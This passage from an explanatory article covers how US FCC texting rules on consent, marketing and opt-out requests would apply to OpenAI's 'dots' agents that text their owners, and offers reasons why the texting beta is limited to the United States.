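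An owner who agreed to useful updates didn't clearly agree to marketing. The FCC requires written consent for marketing by autodialer, a stricter rule than it applies to ordinary information. "The store accepted your refund" is information, but "This store also has a sale on speakers" could be marketing, particularly if the store pays OpenAI.

The consent also belongs to the person who gave it, so it doesn't carry over to a stranger who later gets their phone number. Checking the FCC's database of reassigned numbers helps protect privacy and can also protect the sender from liability if the database was wrong.

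Under FCC rules in force since April 2025, people can withdraw consent in any reasonable way, and the sender has up to ten business days to comply. The rules list several words that count as withdrawal, including "stop", "end" and "cancel". An owner might use any of these to give an instruction about an order. The rules allow the sender one confirmation text within five minutes, and if the person had agreed to more than one kind of message, the sender can use it to ask what they meant. A dot could reply, "Should I stop the order, or stop texting you?" If the owner didn't answer, the safest course would be to do both.

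These rules apply less clearly to iMessage and RCS, which carry messages over the internet instead of as SMS. The FCC's interpretation also carries less weight since the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that federal trial courts don't have to follow it in these cases. A careful company would honor "stop" anyway. The legal risk is small, but an owner who keeps getting texts after asking for them to stop will probably cancel the subscription before taking legal action.

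### Why only in the United States

OpenAI gave no reason for starting the texting beta in the United States. It says it started dots with Pro subscribers because they are eager early adopters who help it make the product more reliable, but that doesn't explain the choice of country, since Canada and Japan have eager early adopters too.

Privacy law is one possible explanation. In September, Forlini (2026) suggested in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* that strict data protection rules might be why dots weren't available in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI brought dots to those places on December 2, but apparently without texting. Privacy law could still matter, because texting means another company, Linq, also handles the messages. But it can't explain why Canadians have to wait as well.

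A simpler explanation for limiting the beta to the US is that messaging systems differ by country. Each country has its own operators, rules for business senders and level of RCS support, so a beta in one country avoids having to test all of them at once. The US also has a large share of iPhone owners who use iMessage every day. This is a guess, but it explains the exclusion of every other country better than privacy law does.

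It would also make Europe harder than Canada. People in much of Europe text mainly on WhatsApp, and many of them rarely open the apps where a dot on iMessage and RCS would appear. OpenAI already has ChatGPT on WhatsApp there, but a dot on WhatsApp would rely on Meta to carry the texts of an agent that competes with Muse.
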